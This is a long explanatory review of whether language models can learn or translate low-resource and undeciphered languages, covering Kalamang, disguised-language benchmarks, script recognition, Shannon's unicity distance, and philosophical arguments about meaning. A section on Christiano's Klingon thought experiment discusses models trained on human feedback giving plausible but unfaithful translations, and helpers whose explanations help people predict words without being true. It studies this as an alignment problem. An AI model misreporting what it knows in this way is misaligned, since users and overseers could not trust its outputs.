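| Task | None right | All five right |
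|---|---|---|
| Give the word for an English meaning | 1,272 | 29 |
| Give the English meaning of a word | 1,209 | 20 |
| Name the language a word comes from | 1,350 | 9 |
| Translate its own answer back to the same English word | 811 | 69 |

In about 90% of the varieties, the model produced none of the five words. It was consistent more often than it was correct, often because it gave a word from a different language and then translated that word back to the intended English one.

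The model's knowledge of a language could be patchy. When asked for the Hawaiian word for "moon", it gave the Portuguese word, "lua". But it correctly translated the Hawaiian word, "mahina", when asked what it meant. GPT-3 had similar difficulty with facts that it had learned in only one direction.

The wrong answers tended to be words from larger related languages, most often Indonesian for Austronesian languages and Swahili for Niger-Congo ones. Similarity helps a model continue an English sentence that wasn't in its training data, but here it led the model to substitute a related language that it handled better. When asked to identify languages, the model sometimes named Pig Latin or Wakanda, the fictional country in Marvel comics. In 40 cases, it answered that a real word did not exist.

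These word lists were online when OpenAI collected GPT-3's training data, and 176 of them were on Wikipedia. The model may therefore have been trained on many of the answers without learning to produce them. A word that appears in only one list gives a model little to learn from, whereas the Portuguese word "lua" (moon) appears in a great many sentences.

### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

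If there is too little text to train on, a user can put a description of the language in the prompt instead. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues tried this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023) with Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that has almost no written texts. They gave language models a 500-page Kalamang grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, along with a word list and some translated sentences.

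Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) report in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that the models could translate to some extent, but not as well as a person who did not speak Kalamang and had the same materials. This comparison has some weaknesses. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that each test had only 50 short, easy sentences and that the person may have learned from them during the test. In a later evaluation of Google's Gemini, the person also rated the model's translations and their own.

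#### Explanations and translated examples

A grammar book contains explanations of how a language works and examples with English translations. To find out which of these helped, Aycock and colleagues split the Kalamang book into explanations and examples and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters and words it shares with a reference translation.

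| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples from the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples, a word list and 400 more translated sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, a word list and the 400 sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

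Adding the explanations to the examples did not improve translation into English. It seemed to improve translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but that gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers made the examples clearer with a word-by-word analysis. Across all the prompts, the score depended mainly on how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in the prompt. When given without the examples, the explanations may have helped only because they contain Kalamang words.

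The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini already knew to some extent. The whole Guarani grammar lowered the score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2. With only the grammar's translated examples, the score was 25.8.

Aycock and colleagues conclude that people who want to improve machine translation for small languages should collect translated sentences rather than write grammars. But they don't completely separate grammar from examples. The word-by-word analyses, for instance, also give grammatical information by marking which noun is the object. In a separate test, Gemini had to distinguish real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. It did best with the examples and a list of grammatical features for Kalamang and English, so it could make some use of grammar presented in a suitable form.

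#### Translating from rules alone

Petty and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can follow grammar rules. They invented pairs of languages and gave GPT-5 all the rules for translating between them. They illustrate the kind of rule with English and Japanese:

VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩

A verb phrase (VP) has the verb (VB) before the noun phrase (NP) in English and after it in Japanese. To translate "I open the box" into Japanese, one applies this rule to reorder it as "I the box open", then looks up each part to get "watashi wa hako wo akemasu". With invented languages, the model can't have seen the words before, and a program can check whether a translation is exactly right.

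GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, so it could translate from rules without example translations. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammar grew towards several thousand rules, which Petty and colleagues consider the size needed for a human language. It also fell when sentences exceeded about 20 words. The order of subject, verb and object made no significant difference, although GPT-4 had struggled with English when the word order was changed.

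Verb endings affected GPT-5's results, which were worst when the language it was translating into had endings for person and number and the original language had none. Among scripts, results were best in the Latin alphabet, worse in Cyrillic, worse again in Hebrew, and very poor in Hebrew with vowel marks. The words were equally new in every script, so this gap must come from the model's familiarity with the characters or from how the script is split into tokens.

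These results limit Aycock and colleagues' conclusion but don't contradict their measurements, because GPT-5 is a newer model than Gemini 1.5 Flash and a list of explicit rules is much easier to apply than 500 pages written for linguists. Petty and colleagues also found that most errors were wrong, invented or untranslated words, so finding the right word was a large part of the difficulty in both studies.

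#### Training a model to use the materials

Developers can also train a model to make better use of a dictionary and examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to do this with Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The prompts contained dictionary entries, translated sentences and usually two passages from a grammar. During training, they scored the model's translations with chrF, a version of chrF++ that ignores whole words.

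The researchers trained the model on varieties of Romansh, a language spoken in Switzerland, and on seven other small languages. Then they tested it on five languages that were not in this training and had no close relatives in it. They compared it with a copy they had trained on the correct translations in the ordinary way.

| Model | Romansh varieties used in training | Five new languages |
|---|---|---|
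| Before this training | 34 | 18 |
| Trained on correct translations | 60 | 9 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 52 | 27 |

Training on correct translations taught the model more about Romansh but made it worse at new languages, apparently because the model relied less on the prompt. With reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the quality of the result, the model learned a more general skill. The scores are still low, and no human evaluators checked the translations. Some of the five languages were probably not new to the model, since Guarani and Wolof, for example, have text on the web. The most convincing case is Kalamang, where the score rose from 26 to 35.

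The researchers also trained and tested versions that each left out one of the materials. For translation into Kalamang, the score fell by 1.5 points without the grammar passages, 7.3 without the translated sentences and 8.4 without the dictionary. The small drop for the grammar passages may understate the value of grammar, because the program chose the passages by matching runs of characters and could easily miss the relevant rule.

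One Kalamang sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." A version of the model given no materials translated it as "Rustam sees and hears the sound", which is fluent but shares only the name with the correct translation. With all the materials, the model produced "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold."

### Known languages in disguise

Few people can judge a Kalamang translation, and the available texts are short. Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *RASHID*, avoid this problem by disguising well-known languages. They replace each letter with another one throughout, swapping consonants only with consonants and vowels only with vowels. In one version, the Spanish sentence "Esta es una frase de ejemplo" ("This is an example sentence") becomes:

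*Okjí ok áfí plíko yo osoñztó.*

In the altered Spanish, every "e" becomes "o", every "s" becomes "k", and so on. The words look new, but the grammar and the relations between words stay the same. The researchers make the same replacements in the dictionary and the examples, then present the result to the model as a newly discovered language. They can convert its answers back and check them with existing Spanish tools. They did this with ten languages, including German, Turkish, Hindi and Vietnamese.

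#### Whether the model could undo the disguise

The test would not measure language learning if the model could simply work out the letter replacements. With 21 consonants and 5 vowels, there are 21! × 5!, or about 6 × 10²¹, ways to replace consonants with consonants and vowels with vowels. The number of possibilities alone doesn't prevent a model from finding the right one, since people solve similar puzzles in newspapers by looking for common letters and short words.

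Bafna and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5.1 to undo it. They gave it 150 texts from five of the languages and told it to guess the language, work out the replacements, recover the original text and translate it into English. The model usually guessed the wrong language. It guessed English for disguised French and Turkish, for example, and its recovered texts had almost nothing in common with the originals. Here are the average chrF scores for the English translations:

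| What GPT-5.1 received | Score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 61 |
| Disguised text with all the aids | 42 |
| Disguised text with all the aids and instructions to undo the disguise | 36 |
| Disguised text alone | 26 |
| Disguised text alone with instructions to undo the disguise | 23 |

The model thus relied on the aids, and trying to undo the disguise made its translations worse. These findings apply only to short texts and this kind of prompt. The researchers accept that a model might succeed with much more text or with suitable training.

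In the table, translations from the disguised text alone scored 26 even though they were unrelated to the originals. Disguising the text lowered the score by 35 points, and the aids recovered 16 of them.

#### Which aids helped

The researchers started with dictionary meanings, then added the other aids one at a time: three translated examples, the dictionary forms of inflected words, grammatical labels for each word and a short description of the language's syntax. Translation into English improved as they added more aids. Translation into the disguised languages was hardly better than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent, at least on measures that account for meaning.

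Even the translations into English were poor. Another language model listed the errors in each translation, and a single critical error was enough to produce the worst possible score. Only 12% of translations into English and 1% of translations out of English did better than that. Bafna and colleagues also read samples of the output and judged it unusable in both directions.

Many errors came from the dictionary. A search for the closest match to the German "parasoziale" led the model to write about "paranoid relationships" instead of parasocial ones. In a phrase about a firm famous for its sausages, the French dictionary supplied "ferme", which means "farm". The model also mistranslated expressions such as "in other words" because it combined the translations of the separate words.

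A dictionary that covered nearly every word form helped considerably, especially for translation into English. For translation from English, starting from a related language helped. For example, the researchers first translated the English into ordinary Hindi, then had the model translate the Hindi into disguised Marathi. The word order improved because Hindi and Marathi have similar word order, but the overall scores rose only slightly.

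Disguised languages are an imperfect substitute for rare ones. Real languages often share words with their relatives, as Catalan does with Spanish, which can help a model understand them. The disguise removes that help and also splits words into less familiar tokens. But few rare languages have dictionaries and translated examples as good as the ones in this experiment.

### Puzzles in unfamiliar languages

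Linguistics olympiads are competitions in which school students work out a language's rules from a few words or sentences and their translations. Each puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, so students don't have to know the language. A model's training data may include the language, however, so LINGOLY-TOO, a set of olympiad puzzles for testing models, disguises the spelling to make prior knowledge less useful.

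Shih, Lin and Hsieh (2025), in *Reasoning Over the Glyphs*, took a similar approach with five puzzles about scripts. They replaced each written sign with a numbered placeholder, sometimes adding a picture or description of the sign, and tested GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One puzzle was about Malayalam, which tens of millions of people in India speak. All three models got almost everything right with the real Malayalam letters. With placeholders, GPT-4o and Gemini were much worse at applying the same grammar rules. Claude still did very well when it also had pictures of the signs, perhaps because it recognized them.

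Another puzzle used Meroitic, an ancient African script. The solver had to discover that it runs from right to left and that a consonant sign includes a vowel unless another sign changes it. The models generally failed to find these rules, even when given the real characters. Claude did best, matching 6 of 12 items correctly.

The contrast suggests that the models solved the Malayalam puzzle partly from what they had learned in training. But five puzzles are too few to establish a general pattern, and all three models date from 2024. The placeholders themselves may also be hard to work with, since a person would probably work more slowly if numbers replaced every letter.

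### Reading unfamiliar scripts

Some texts in rare scripts exist only as photographs or scans, so a model has to recognize the characters before it can do anything else. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026), in *GlotOCR Bench*, tested 14 models on this task with images of text in 158 scripts. They counted a transcription as correct if its character errors came to no more than 5% of the length of the text. These are the percentages for three of the models, averaged over the scripts in each group:

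| Model | Latin | Nine other common scripts | 148 remaining scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3 | 82.7 | 7.7 |
| dots.ocr | 91.8 | 78.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 1.6 |

No model averaged higher than 7.7% across the 148 scripts in the last group, though a model could still read a few of them well. The group includes ancient scripts such as Linear B, but also Khmer, Sinhala and Ethiopic, which tens of millions of people use.

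The models seldom left the answer blank, except for dots.ocr, which gave no answer 42% of the time. On average, 68% of the models' answers were in the wrong script, often a better-known relative of the right one. For example, they might transcribe Gujarati in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, or Coptic in Greek letters. GPT-3 made the same kind of mistake when it gave Indonesian words for smaller Austronesian languages.

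Kargaran and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 the names of the language and script and a list of the characters in the image. This made no difference for 125 of the 149 scripts in that test, because the model could not match the listed characters to the shapes in the picture.

Neither GPT-4.1 nor Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was its developer's strongest model when the study came out in April 2026, so the best systems may do better. The results also apply only to images. Typing an inscription in Latin letters, as scholars usually do with Linear A, means the model doesn't have to recognize the signs, but it still needs some way to learn what the words mean.

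## Whether text alone can reveal what an unknown language means

Reading the signs of an inscription and understanding its language are separate problems, and scholars sometimes solve one without the other.

| | Known language | Unknown language |
|---|---|---|
| Known script | A German newspaper | Etruscan, in an alphabet derived from Greek |
| Unknown script | Linear B until 1952, when Michael Ventris worked out that its language was Greek | The Phaistos Disc, a stamped clay disc from Crete |

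Linear A mostly belongs in the top right of the table. Commenting on Language Log's *Undeciphered writing systems* (2026), David Marjanović writes that he wouldn't really call it undeciphered. Scholars can read most of its signs by way of Linear B, and most of the documents are accounts, so one can tell what they are about, but nobody understands the language. It is not even clear whether the signs of the Indus script, found on Bronze Age seals from South Asia, represent a language.

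An unknown script is easier to decipher if it records a known language, because the solver can recognize when a solution is right. Once Ventris had the right sound values, Greek words appeared throughout the Linear B tablets. Scholars can read the Iouktas inscription aloud, but they don't recognize the language.

### Text, anchors and checks

Undeciphered languages usually have little text, no anchor (outside evidence that ties the signs to known sounds or meanings), and nobody who can check a proposed translation.

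Place names can serve as an anchor instead of a bilingual text. Ventris guessed that certain words on the tablets from Crete were the names of Cretan towns, which gave him sounds to start from. Dictionary-like resources can also help a lot. In *Translating a Language You Don't Know In the Chinese Room*, Hermjakob, May and colleagues gave people who knew no Uyghur the same resources as a translation program. The participants produced fluent and nearly adequate English translations, using their knowledge of English and the world to fill the gaps.

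A decipherment can be checked against evidence that the solver did not use. The archaeologist Carl Blegen tried Ventris's sound values on a newly found tablet with small drawings of vessels. The signs beside the three-legged cauldrons read *ti-ri-po-de*, or "tripods". After that, few people doubted the decipherment for long.

A language can have some of these things and lack others. Kalamang has very little text, but it has a grammar book as an anchor and speakers who can check a translation. If archaeologists found a million Linear A tablets, they would have plenty of text but still no anchor and no check. Marc Zender, an anthropologist at Tulane University quoted on Language Log, thinks decipherment is nearly impossible without a language that scholars know or can reconstruct. For a cipher, one can calculate how much text is enough to solve it.

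### How much text a cipher needs

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon calculated how much coded text is enough to leave only one possible solution. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another one throughout has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, so specifying the key takes log₂ 26! ≈ 88.4 bits.

The predictability of English limits which keys are plausible. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every point, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits of information. In real English, a letter carries only about 1.5 bits. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of the language.

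Now suppose someone tries every key on a coded text of N letters. A wrong key gives a more or less random string, which has a chance of about 2^(−3.2N) of being sensible English. So:

expected number of wrong keys that give sensible English ≈ 2^(88.4 − 3.2N)

| Letters of coded text | Wrong keys that would still fit |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | about 22 million |
| 28 | about 0.4 |
| 40 | about one in a trillion |

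The number falls to 1 when N is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. This is the unicity distance, the size of the key divided by the redundancy per letter. Pommerening makes the same calculation in *Theoretical Security*.

Shannon also reached about 27 letters, but with a different calculation. He put the redundancy at only 2.3 bits, which would give 38 letters, but he also allowed for short messages not containing every letter and so depending on only part of the key. The two results agree partly by luck. He reports that, according to experiments, the true figure is between 20 and 30.

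A unique solution can still be hard to find. Shannon calculated that a machine testing a million keys a second would need about 3 trillion years to find the right one. People solve such puzzles quickly because they can test a guess about one letter at a time, and each guess rules out a huge number of keys. The disguised Spanish that Bafna and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 had a key of about 72 bits. If Spanish is as redundant as English, 23 letters should be enough to determine the key, and their example sentence is that long. GPT-5.1 still failed to undo the disguise on short texts like this.

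### Why the solver has to know the language

Shannon assumed that the solver knows the message is in English and how common different English letters and letter combinations are. In one example, he took text from a random place in a book, starting partway through "increases to" with "creases to", and coded it with a shift cipher. He then compared the 26 possible readings using tables of English letter frequencies. After four letters, two readings remained, and the wrong one was more likely, at 63% to 37%. The fifth letter left only the right one. Without the English tables, he would have had no reason to prefer any of the 26 readings, however long the text.

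Not knowing *which* known language the text is in matters much less. Shannon treats uncertainty about the type of cipher as an extra part of the key, and uncertainty about the language can be treated the same way. Choosing among 7,000 languages adds log₂ 7,000 ≈ 13 bits to the key, so the solver needs about four more letters of text, provided they have good statistics for all the languages. But Minoan may not be related to any language on the list. Shannon mentions a similar case, an intercepted message between Martian invaders, where he thinks any starting probabilities would be too uncertain to mean anything.

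Solving a cipher also produces text in a language that the solver already understands. The 28 letters are enough to recover English text from a cipher, but not to learn English. Solving a Minoan text as if it were a cipher would still leave it in Minoan, a language no one understands.

The calculation is still useful for judging claims of decipherment. Shannon advises trusting a solution only if it works for a text considerably longer than the unicity distance. That distance grows quickly if solvers have extra choices. If they can choose between two readings of each letter, they gain one bit of freedom per letter, which leaves only 2.2 bits of redundancy to narrow down the key, so they need 40 letters instead of 28. With ten possible readings per letter, the added freedom is 3.3 bits, which is more than the redundancy, so no amount of text would single out one solution. A proposed reading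 of Linear A that borrows words from several languages and adjusts the sound values to fit has a similar problem.

### Arguments that text is not enough

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the best-known argument that evidence can fail to settle a translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among people who have had no contact with the outside world. Dolan (1967) quotes the passage in which Quine distinguishes this "radical translation" from easier cases. The linguist can't rely on related words, as a translator between Frisian and English can, or on expressions that a shared culture has long treated as equivalent, as a translator between Hungarian and English can.

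In Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit", but it could also mean a brief stage in a rabbit's life or an attached part of a rabbit, since all three are present on the same occasions. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and any of the guesses could fit the answer if that phrase were translated differently. Quine concludes that translation is indeterminate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains this as the claim that there are always alternative translations and no objective fact decides between them. According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), the conclusion rests on the premise that observable behaviour is the only evidence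 anyone has for what words mean.

Quine's linguist can see the rabbit and ask questions, so someone with only text is in a worse position. But Quine's argument applies to German as much as to Minoan, and people translate German well by any ordinary standard. It therefore can't explain why German is translatable and Linear A is not. If a scholar couldn't tell whether a Minoan word meant "rabbit" or "wine", narrowing it down to "rabbit" or "rabbit stage" would be substantial progress.

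#### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller apply their argument directly to language models. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns and learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place in the conversation.

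The octopus can manage small talk. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, it can reply with something like "Cool idea", because people reply to such messages that way. Then the islander reports being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so it almost follows from this definition that a system trained only on text lacks what it would need to learn meaning. Someone who thinks meaning is something else can reject the definition without disputing the octopus thought experiment.

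The bear example is a weaker test of understanding than it seems. The octopus fails partly because the islanders had never discussed bears. Web text contains a lot of advice about them, so a current model can answer sensibly about bears and sticks whether or not it knows what they are. Translation is a different test. If octopuses had a language, the octopus would have to connect "coconut" with something in that language, and good replies in English wouldn't show that it could.

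#### The library in Thailand

Bender's later thought experiment is closer to decipherment. In a 2023 essay, she asks readers who don't know Thai to imagine being in the National Library of Thailand with food and unlimited time. Someone has removed every book with pictures or writing in another language. She thinks they could find many patterns and even learn to continue a Thai sentence convincingly, but would never find out what it meant.

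This assumes that patterns within Thai don't correspond to anything the reader already knows, which may not be quite true. If the page numbers were in Thai numerals, for example, the reader could work out the digits, because page numbers run in the same order everywhere. The reader could then find dates, prices and tables, and perhaps the names of the months. This would require knowing about counting and calendars, but not a picture or a bilingual text. So part of the disagreement is over whether "text alone" allows the reader to use knowledge of the world.

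### Meaning as a word's role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject Bender and Koller's premise. They argue that a word's meaning comes largely from how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. People understand many words for things they have never seen or that don't exist. On this view, a model that learns from text how "aunt" relates to "sister", "mother" and "niece" would have learned much of what "aunt" means.

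If roles are similar across languages, they might also reveal which words correspond. Here is an invented example, with numbers for how similar the surroundings of two words are:

| English pair | Similarity | Unknown pair | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| fish, water | 0.8 | ka, mi | 0.8 |
| water, boat | 0.6 | ka, lo | 0.6 |
| fish, boat | 0.3 | mi, lo | 0.3 |

"Water" and "ka" both appear in the pairs with values of 0.8 and 0.6, so "ka" should mean "water". Then "mi" means "fish" and "lo" means "boat", which gives translations for three unknown words without using any bilingual text.

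This works only because the two sets of numbers match and no two words have the same pattern. If "boat" were equally similar to "fish" and "water", swapping "fish" and "water" would fit the numbers just as well. And if the speakers of the unknown language kept fish in ponds and used boats only for war, the numbers would differ and might lead to the wrong match. Even if Piantadosi and Hill are right about meaning, it may still be uncertain whether anyone can translate an unknown language.

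### Translation without translated sentences

Researchers have tested this idea on languages that they can check. In 2011, Ravi and Knight, in *Deciphering Foreign Language*, treated foreign text as English in code. McCarthy, in *Deciphering Foreign Language*, a commentary with the same title, explains the method by way of a simpler puzzle in which a made-up string replaces each English word. The method adjusts the parameters θ of a simple translation model to make the foreign sentences f as probable as possible:

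P(f) = sum over English sentences e of P(e) × P_θ(f | e)

P(e) is the probability of the English sentence e, and the second factor is the probability that the code turns e into f. The program needs a good model of English, but no translated sentences.

Shannon's formula gives a rough idea of how much text this takes. If the code replaces each of 10,000 English words with a different string, there are 10,000! possible keys, or about 118,000 bits. Each word would carry 13.3 bits if all were equally likely, but carries only about 7.5, assuming an average of five letters per word. The difference, 5.8 bits per word, is the redundancy, and dividing 118,000 by it gives a unicity distance of about 20,000 words. In practice it would take much more text, because many of the 10,000 words would occur only once or not at all in 20,000 words. For a real foreign language, the key would also have to include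 differences in grammar.

#### Matching embeddings and translating back

Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, and Lample, Conneau and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, replaced the code with neural networks in 2018. Their methods differ in detail but have much in common:

1. Learn embeddings for the words of each language separately, then rotate one set so that its overall shape lines up with the other. Words that end up close together become each other's first translations.
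2. Use these to produce rough translations of real French sentences into English.
3. Train a network to recover the original French from the rough English, and do the same in the other direction.
4. Repeat with the improved networks.

The third step works because the target is always a real sentence, even when the English is poor. But recovering the original doesn't prove that the translation was right. A program that translated "victory" as "defeat" and then "defeat" back as "victory" would recover every sentence perfectly. The mistake can be detected only if "defeat" looks out of place in the English.

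On English and French news, Lample and colleagues' system scored 15.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and Artetxe and colleagues' scored 15.6 from French into English. The translations were poor but far better than chance, and later systems improved on them considerably. Artetxe and colleagues did have a small known link between the languages, because they started the matching from numerals, which French and English write the same way.

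*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers more recent evidence that embeddings have a common shape. The researchers learned to convert one model's embeddings of whole passages into another's without any passages that both models had processed. The converted embeddings were often very close to the correct ones, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.92. This weakens the claim that each model's numbers are arbitrary. But the models had learned from similar text about the same world, and the researchers tested them on English. Matching their embeddings is much easier than matching English with Minoan.

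#### When languages are too different

*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) showed that matching word embeddings can fail. A standard method translated about 82% of English words correctly into Spanish but almost none into Finnish or Estonian. Finnish expresses many meanings through word endings, so *talossa* means "in the house" and *talosta* means "out of the house". One English word therefore corresponds to many Finnish ones, and "in" often has no separate counterpart.

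The method also failed for Spanish when the Spanish and English texts were about different subjects, such as parliamentary debates in one language and medicine in the other. This is worrying for Linear A, because the surviving documents are mostly accounts, while the English text would cover many subjects. For Finnish and Estonian, where the method had otherwise failed, even a weak clue helped. Accuracy rose to around 30% when the researchers let the program start from words with the same spelling in both languages.

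These limits apply to one method, which assumes that the two sets of embeddings have nearly the same shape. Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues study what is possible without that assumption in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. Their work is part of Project CETI, which collects recordings of sperm whales in the hope of understanding them. They start with a set of possible translators and use a model of which English sentences are plausible to find the translator that produces the least nonsense. They prove that, in two simplified models of language, translation errors decrease as the language becomes more complex and as the two languages have more common ground.

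A simplified version of the reasoning resembles Shannon's. If there are K wrong translators, and each produces recognizable nonsense on a fraction p of sentences, independently from one sentence to the next, then after m sentences the expected number that still look right is:

K × (1 − p)^m

With K = 10¹⁰⁰ and p = 0.1, this falls below 1 after about 2,200 sentences. With p = 0.01, it takes about 23,000. The number of translators has surprisingly little effect, because the amount of text needed grows only with the logarithm of that number. The most important factor is whether wrong translations are recognizably wrong. A translator that only confuses two kinds of seabird would hardly ever produce nonsense, so no realistic amount of text would expose it.

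The calculation also assumes that a correct translator is among the candidates and that its output will look plausible in English. Both assumptions are uncertain for whales, which may communicate much that no person has ever written. They are more reasonable for the Minoans, who kept accounts and made offerings as many other peoples did. On this theory, a million varied pages of Minoan could well be enough to narrow down many translations, even without an anchor, but a few thousand signs from accounts are much less promising.

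### A model fluent in English and Klingon

If enough text could in principle determine a translation, a language model trained on that text might already have the information needed to translate. In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (Christiano, 2020), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines having plenty of text in English and in an alien language, Klingon, but no translations and nobody who speaks both. In his scenario, a GPT model trained on the mixture becomes fluent in both languages.

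Christiano thinks such a model would in some sense know a lot about Klingon. It should be able to explain that one phrase is an idiom for great uncertainty, or that a certain word means a small, familiar animal, perhaps something like a frog. He doesn't prove that its knowledge would connect the two languages, and it could in principle have learned to continue text in each language separately.

An experiment by K, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, suggests that a model can form some connection between two languages from text alone. They replaced every character in a body of English text so that it shared none with Spanish, then trained a single model on the altered English and ordinary Spanish. After they taught the model a task in the altered English, it could also do the task in Spanish, almost as well as a model trained with unaltered English.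 However, English and Spanish are similar languages, and both sets of text came from Wikipedia. A larger experiment with natural languages would run into the problem of stray bilingual text in the training data.

#### Why training doesn't make it translate

Even if the model has learned what the language means, training it to predict the next token does not train it to translate faithfully, because, as with Linear A, the training data contains no translations. One reader suggested a prompt saying that researchers had analysed a Klingon phrase and concluded that it roughly means something, with the meaning left for the model to fill in. Another replied that this gives at best a prediction of what human researchers would conclude. If the researchers would probably mistranslate the phrase, the best prediction is a wrong translation.

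The methods in the previous section train a model to translate, but Christiano has three objections to relying on them. They don't get the model to describe its uncertainty or explain a phrase that has no equivalent. He sees no particular reason to think they use everything the model has learned. And they are specific to translation, whereas he wants a method for any subject in which a model has learned more than its users know.

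Human feedback is difficult to use because people who don't know Klingon can't tell which of two translations is better. They would presumably prefer the more fluent or plausible one, and the model would learn to produce translations like that. Christiano also considers debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides. If one argues that "qapla" means "great success" and the other "minor success", they could cite places where the word occurs. But each occurrence is only weak evidence, and interpreting it requires agreement about the surrounding words. The models may also be unable to cite the evidence, just as a Spanish speaker can't list all the conversations from which they learned a word.

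#### A helper that explains Klingon

Christiano has a "vague hope" that a second model, the helper, could make it possible to train the translator. The helper explains Klingon phrases to a person, who then tries to predict the next Klingon word. Training adjusts the helper to improve the person's predictions, which can be checked against the Klingon text without knowing the language. The person later uses the same helper to judge proposed translations, and those judgments train the translator.

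The weakness is that an explanation can improve a prediction without being true. One reader gave the example of a list of fruit in which the next word is Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could lead the person to the right prediction by simply telling them the word, or by inventing a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Training therefore has to favour helpers that only explain what words mean, and Christiano says there is not yet a credible way to specify that preference for complex programs. But a reply in the discussion suggests that for translation, a crude preference for explaining terms might be enough.

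Another approach would be to reward a model for faithful translations between languages that people can check, including honest statements of uncertainty, and hope that it does the same with Klingon. Reinforcement learning on some small languages improved Qwen3-4B's translations of others, which gives this hope a little support, although that model also had a dictionary and examples. However, the reward would equally favour a model that reports what it has worked out about a phrase and one that writes what a human translator would write. These habits usually give the same answer for a language with human translators, but Klingon has none to imitate, and nobody could tell from the translations which habit the model had learned.

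## Attempts to read undeciphered scripts by machine

In 2026, two people outside academia announced that they had read undeciphered scripts with the help of Claude, Anthropic's language model. In June, Tom Di Mino claimed to have read Linear A. In November, Siva Raj, a data scientist, made a similar claim about the Indus script, which appears mostly on small stone seals from what are now Pakistan and north-west India.

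The table shows how little material was available for these attempts. Most of the details come from AI Clambake for Linear A and, for the Indus script, from Live Science's *Will the Indus Valley script ever be deciphered?*, The Observatory's *Crack the Indus Script* and National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026).

| | Linear A | Indus script |
|---|---|---|
| In use | about 1800 to 1450 BC | about 2600 to 1900 BC |
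| Surviving text | about 7,500 characters | over 4,000 objects, or roughly 20,000 signs |
| Length of inscriptions | varies; the Iouktas prayer has 35 signs | about five signs on average |
| Different signs | 73 for syllables, and others for whole words | hundreds, but scholars disagree on the number |
| Signs with accepted sound values | the 60 syllables it shares with Linear B | none |
| Suggested languages | Semitic, Anatolian, or one without known relatives | Dravidian (the family of Tamil), Sanskrit, Munda, or no language at all |
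| Bilingual text | none | none |

The Indus script has more surviving text, but the pieces are too short to be much use. In a prayer of 35 signs, a reader can check whether a proposed meaning for one word makes sense beside the next. A seal with five signs, which may hold only a name, gives little context for such a check.

Claude's training data almost certainly include much scholarship about Linear A and the Indus script, so its output can repeat old proposals. Cyrus Gordon argued in the journal *Antiquity* in 1957 that Linear A was Semitic. Scholars who favour a Dravidian language for the Indus script have long suggested that the fish sign stands for *mīn*, which means both "fish" and "star" in Tamil. If a model produces either idea, that is not independent evidence for it.

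### Whether the Indus signs write a language

A group at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai studied the order of the Indus signs without trying to interpret them. According to The Indian Express' *The Indus Code*, they used entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next sign is. For pairs of neighbouring signs a and b, one can calculate it like this:

entropy = − sum over all pairs of P(a, b) × log₂ P(b | a)

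Conditional entropy is the lowest loss, in bits, that a model could reach by predicting each sign from the one before it. If every sign always had the same successor, the entropy would be 0. If any of 400 signs could come next with equal probability, it would be about 8.6. The group found that the Indus sequences were more like Sanskrit, Tamil and other languages than like DNA or Western classical music, and concluded that the script probably records a language.

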